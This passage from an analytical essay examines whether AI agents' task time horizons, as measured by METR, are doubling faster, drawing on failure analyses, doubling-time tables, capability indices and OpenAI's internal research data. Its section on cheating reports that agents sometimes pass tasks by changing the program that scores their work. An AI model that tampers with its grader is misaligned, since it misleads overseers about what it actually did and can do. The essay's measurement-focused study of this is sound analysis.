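One reply to the objection is that good notes can turn a long task into a series of linked short ones, and some evidence supports this. Luo and colleagues cleared an agent's history whenever it neared the context limit and had the agent reread its own notes. They report that extra steps were more useful with this method than when the history was left to grow. Chen and colleagues also found in their survey that the same model can complete longer tasks when developers improve the software around it.

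However, agents may not use the notes they keep. In its best-known runs of the vending business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never looked one up, while the person wrote down a few things worth keeping, such as suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a more recent experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could record lessons from a complex board game, but none of them played any better after 30 games. Notes also can't help with what the agent left out, so an agent that saw no reason to record the shared X-ray machine won't find it in its notes in week seven.

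Another reply is that few people work for months without feedback either. A programmer typically shows work to colleagues or customers every week or so. An agent that could do a good week's work and respond well to comments might never have to manage three months alone. This is a plausible description of most jobs, but it assumes that agents can act on feedback. The research agents received reviews that raised many of the same problems as the human experts did, but they gave serious and minor criticisms similar weight and kept to their plan.

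A human supervisor could have told the agents to start again, but the supervisor would then be supplying the judgement, and the agents' own time horizon would still be about a week. That arrangement could be very useful to an employer without making time horizons grow faster.

The best defense of the argument for faster doublings is that an agent may need to learn to meet each new demand only once. If it learns to keep a reliable record over ten sessions, it may be able to do so over a hundred. Lifland and Jurkovic assume this in their model for large codebases, missing feedback and parallel projects. The improvement in vending-machine agents is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it, because nobody outside the companies knows what practice the newer models had. A direct test would be to train an agent to run the business for one simulated month and then have it run the business for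 twelve.

How often new demands appear matters more than whether they exist. In the AI 2027 forecast's superexponential case, the time horizon can double any number of times within 45 months. A single new demand that took ten months to learn would raise this limit to 55 months, and growth would still be superexponential. If every third doubling instead brought a new demand that took six months to learn, doublings would take at least two months on average, however well older skills carried over, and growth would eventually become exponential.

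## What the record of frontier agents shows

If skills learned on short tasks carry over better as tasks get longer, the models that companies have released since 2019 should show signs of it. How fast horizons double depends on two quantities:

doubling time = capability needed per doubling / capability gained per month

Kokotajlo's argument implies that each doubling of the time horizon takes less added capability than the one before, which would shorten the doubling time. But companies can also shorten it by raising capability faster, for example by spending more on computing power. Faster doublings alone would therefore not confirm his argument.

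### How older and newer agents fail

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. These are general skills, so this account fits the idea that skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones.

Part of their evidence comes from reading failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a year later. The last two columns of the table give a rough conversion to failures per 100 attempts, based on the models' success rates of 30% and 54% on HCAST, which supplied most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. This conversion assumes that the sampled failures were typical of those tasks.

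| Cause of failure | GPT-4, 31 runs | o1, 32 runs | GPT-4, per 100 attempts | o1, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 | 18 | 23 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 | 27 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On this estimate, o1 failed 24 fewer times per 100 attempts, and repeated failed actions fell by just as much. The samples are small, but a drop from 12 runs to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The other rows are harder to interpret because o1 completed more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Its planning may have improved even though planning failures were about as common.

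The runs show the same change. GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and never fixed the error despite many attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also damaged a file with several failed edits, but then switched to rewriting the whole file. Tool use also improved. GPT-3 could not write a valid tool call even after a reminder of the format, GPT-4o sometimes wrote a program into a file one line at a time, and o1-preview edited files without trouble.

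This is good evidence that error recovery lengthened horizons, but most of that gain has already been made. An agent that repeats failed actions in only 3 of 100 attempts can gain at most three more successes by eliminating that mistake. Further growth has to come from something else, such as checking work before submitting it.

Specialised knowledge may also have contributed. Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer models did better than older ones at training machine-learning models, analysing compiled programs and solving security puzzles, which all require expertise. The newer models still had some general weaknesses. In one task, agents had access to instructions for a piece of software, but they typically guessed the commands and opened the instructions only after an error.

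### Doubling times since 2019

METR published these doubling times for the 50% horizon in January 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets where it gave them.

| Models released | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Time horizons appear to have grown more than twice as fast since 2024 as they have on average since 2019. However, the measured growth rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter on the new task suite, mostly because the new suite lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

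Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons may have grown faster since 2024 because developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in sequence. They think this training is more likely than not to keep growth above its earlier rate, since it may lengthen horizons more efficiently than training models to predict more text.

They also accept that the training could have been a one-time boost. If so, growth will slow once developers have made the easy improvements, but METR's chart would look the same until then.

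Capability may also have grown faster for reasons unrelated to task length. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. If each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of index points, that acceleration would cut the doubling time almost in half, even if skills carried over from short tasks to long ones no better than before. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI assistance with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

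In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty in the calculation had made the success curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The horizon had doubled about six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so the 89-day doubling time should lengthen by only about 5%.

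Other estimates of the doubling time are also longer than 89 days. METR (2026) says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper, doubling about every three and a half months. Later estimates, including one by AI Futures Project, are about four months. These figures cover different periods and success rates, so they don't show that growth has slowed, but they give no sign that the doubling time is still falling.

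Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to early 2025 very well, while a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, fitted poorly. In a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The poor fit is therefore evidence against acceleration that abrupt, but much weaker evidence against the AI 2027 forecast, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

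A 10% shortening would be hard to see at first. The table shows the 80% horizons that follow from the forecast's starting figures.

| Date | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 95 minutes | 115 minutes |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |

After one year, the two predictions differ by only about a fifth, while METR's uncertainty intervals often range from half to double the central estimate. After two years, the predictions differ almost fourfold, so a second year of measurements could distinguish them if METR can measure horizons that long.

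### Capability per doubling

A more direct test compares time horizons with a separate measure of general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. If tasks require fewer and fewer new skills as they get longer, each doubling of the horizon should come with a smaller rise in the index than the last.

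The table uses index scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150.0 for GPT-5 and 155.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's 50% horizons for the three models are 3.5, 214 and 719 minutes.

| Period | Rise in the index | Doublings | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24.2 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The fall from 4.1 to 3.2 is in the direction Kokotajlo's argument predicts. Its size is also close to what the AI Futures Model implies at its default setting, in which each doubling needs 8% less progress than the last. If equal progress in that model means equal index points, 4.1 would fall to about 2.9 in the second period.

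But small changes in the data can reverse the result. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes. Because GPT-5 ends one period and begins the next, an error in its horizon moves the two figures in opposite directions.

| Assumption | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimates | 4.1 points per doubling | 3.2 |
| GPT-5's horizon was 117 minutes | 4.8 | 2.1 |
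| GPT-5's horizon was 264 minutes | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5's horizon was 480 minutes | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes | 4.1 | 5.5 |

If GPT-5's horizon were only 50 minutes longer than METR's estimate, there would be no fall. The last row uses METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 with publicly available tasks left out. METR's estimate for GPT-5 comes from before the March correction, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from after it. A corrected estimate for GPT-5 would probably be somewhat lower, which would make the fall look larger.

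Data from a newer model suggest the opposite. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. Second-hand reports of METR's latest results suggest that its horizon is about 40 hours. If so, the horizon doubled 1.7 times after Opus 4.6 while the index rose by 11.4 points. That is 6.6 points per doubling, more than in either earlier period. But METR measured the two models on different task suites, so this figure is at least as uncertain as the others.

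In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam reports Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to about one doubling in the time horizon, and uses it to estimate 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These estimates can't test whether doublings are getting easier, because the rule assumes that every doubling needs the same rise in capability.

Another weakness of the index for this purpose is that its scale depends on the statistical formula that links a model's capability to its benchmark scores. A different formula could keep every model in the same order but stretch the upper end of the scale, so that 5.6 points among recent models became 8. The points needed per doubling would then appear to rise.

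In their re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian avoid part of this problem by estimating capability from the tasks themselves. After rescaling, their capability scores for the leading models match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so each doubling of the horizon came with nearly the same gain in capability. The match is partly a result of METR's method, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty.

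Without that assumption, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but that each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes required about the same additional capability. This finding is better evidence than the comparison with Epoch's index, because it uses results from 26 AIs on the same 228 tasks instead of three uncertain horizons. It counts against the claim that doublings had begun to get easier by the time AIs' horizons reached several hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could change again on tasks longer than those in the suite, where Kokotajlo expects the effect to be strongest.

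### Horizons at 50% and 80% success

General skills should lengthen both the 50% and 80% time horizons. If an agent learned to check its work and halved its error rate on every task, both horizons would double. If it instead learned to do some kinds of long task but not others of the same length, its 50% horizon could grow while its 80% horizon barely moved.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 50% and 80% success grew at almost the same rate through early 2025, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively. The gap then seemed to widen. The 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon for earlier models, and nearly eleven times as long for Claude Opus 4.5.

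Much of that widening may come from METR's choice of curve. The curve leaves almost no room for failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the whole fit shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR measured this effect by changing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours, and the gap between the two horizons narrowed from roughly tenfold to fourfold.

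METR also found that curves with the same slope for every agent predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than curves with a separate slope for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian obtained the same result on nearly all their measures. With a shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every agent, so the data give little reason to think that the ratio has changed. General skills should keep the ratio constant, but developers could also keep it constant by steadily teaching agents new skills for both short and long tasks.

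### Horizons in other kinds of work

General skills should also lengthen horizons at similar rates in different fields, even if agents start from different levels. If progress instead depends on training with automatic scoring, horizons should grow fastest on tasks a computer can check. Ord points out that all of METR's tasks can be checked this way, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

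In some fields, task length hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a July 2025 METR study that found this for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found it across a broad range of paid work. An AI may fail a question about a video that a person can answer in seconds, yet easily answer one that takes a person much longer. In such fields, a time horizon is a poor measure of capability, and its growth is weak evidence about whether skills carry over.

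Even within software, the apparent growth rate depends on who estimates the task lengths. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024, probably in part because the benchmark's time estimates are too short for easy tasks. Four bugs labelled "under 15 minutes" took METR's testers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Such underestimates make weaker models' horizons too short, so later progress looks faster than it was.

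The best evidence for general skills is that models improved about equally on messier and tidier tasks. Kwa and colleagues measured messiness by checking each longer task for 16 features of real work, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or a need to coordinate in real time. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points at a given task length. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 points on both the messier and the tidier half.

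However, no task had more than 8 of the 16 features, and the average was 3.2. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The equal gains therefore show that skills carried over to moderately messy tasks, but not whether they carry over to the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Naam finds no growth in time horizons for much of 2026 in OpenAI's internal data, which cover real work. He estimates that over the first seven months of the year, the company's agents had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on research tasks. July's results were similar to the average for those seven months. If the horizon had been 15 minutes in January and had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 42 minutes by July.

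Even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed had needed human intervention. A person who corrects an agent halfway through supplies some of the planning and error recovery that the agent is supposed to have carried over from shorter tasks.

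These figures are evidence that growth on METR's tasks overstates growth in useful independent work, but the flat horizon is hard to interpret because researchers tend to give better agents harder jobs. If a 15-minute task in July was harder than one in January, the agents could have improved a lot while their measured horizon stayed the same. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks and METR's aren't directly comparable.

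In November, Naam concluded from newer data, which OpenAI had compiled with a revised method, that OpenAI's 80% horizon did grow between June and October, but much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He puts the remaining gap between the companies' horizons and the METR horizons predicted from Epoch's index at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Those predictions are extrapolations, so the gaps depend on the five-point rule as well as on the companies' data.

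The same OpenAI data are weak evidence that skills carry over to longer tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If they had failed at a constant rate per hour, they would have succeeded on only 21% of the longer tasks.

One explanation is that many failures come from problems that have little to do with task length, such as unclear instructions or a broken tool. These failures would keep the 80% horizon short, because it depends on agents almost never failing short tasks, even though agents completed many longer ones. But staff may also give agents only the long tasks that suit them. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart unless OpenAI assigns tasks at random or publishes how staff chose them.

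### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

The latest horizons on METR's older suite depend heavily on a few tasks. When METR released that suite in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. Researchers estimated the length of the rest.

Agents can also pass a task by cheating, for example by changing the program that scores their work. METR removed or revised dozens of tasks for the January suite, some because they were easy to cheat on. Suppose an agent honestly completes five of ten eight-hour tasks and cheats on two more. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the agent's success rate at that length is 50% and its horizon is eight hours. Counting it as success raises the rate to 70% and, if each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the horizon to almost 19 hours.

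Neither choice is clearly right. The agent didn't do the work, but it might have done it without the shortcut. This difference is more than one doubling, so a change in how often models cheat could look like a change in the growth rate.

An unusual strength in one kind of task can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% without the public tasks, almost entirely because of four optimisation problems from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86% to 100% of its attempts at these problems, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the results genuine. But they may reflect skill at optimisation more than ability on long tasks in general. Improvement in general skills alone should have produced more even gains across the long tasks.

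The estimated task lengths add further error. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates, since a task can be in that group because someone guessed too high. One attempt to correct for this lowered leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

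Longer tasks will let METR measure longer horizons, but they will not solve this problem if researchers still estimate most of the task lengths. A fourfold error equals two doublings, or about eight months of growth at the recent rate. Errors on different tasks partly cancel out, unless researchers tend to misjudge the longest tasks in the same direction. If they increasingly overestimated lengths as tasks got longer, horizons would appear to grow superexponentially even if agents were improving at a constant rate.
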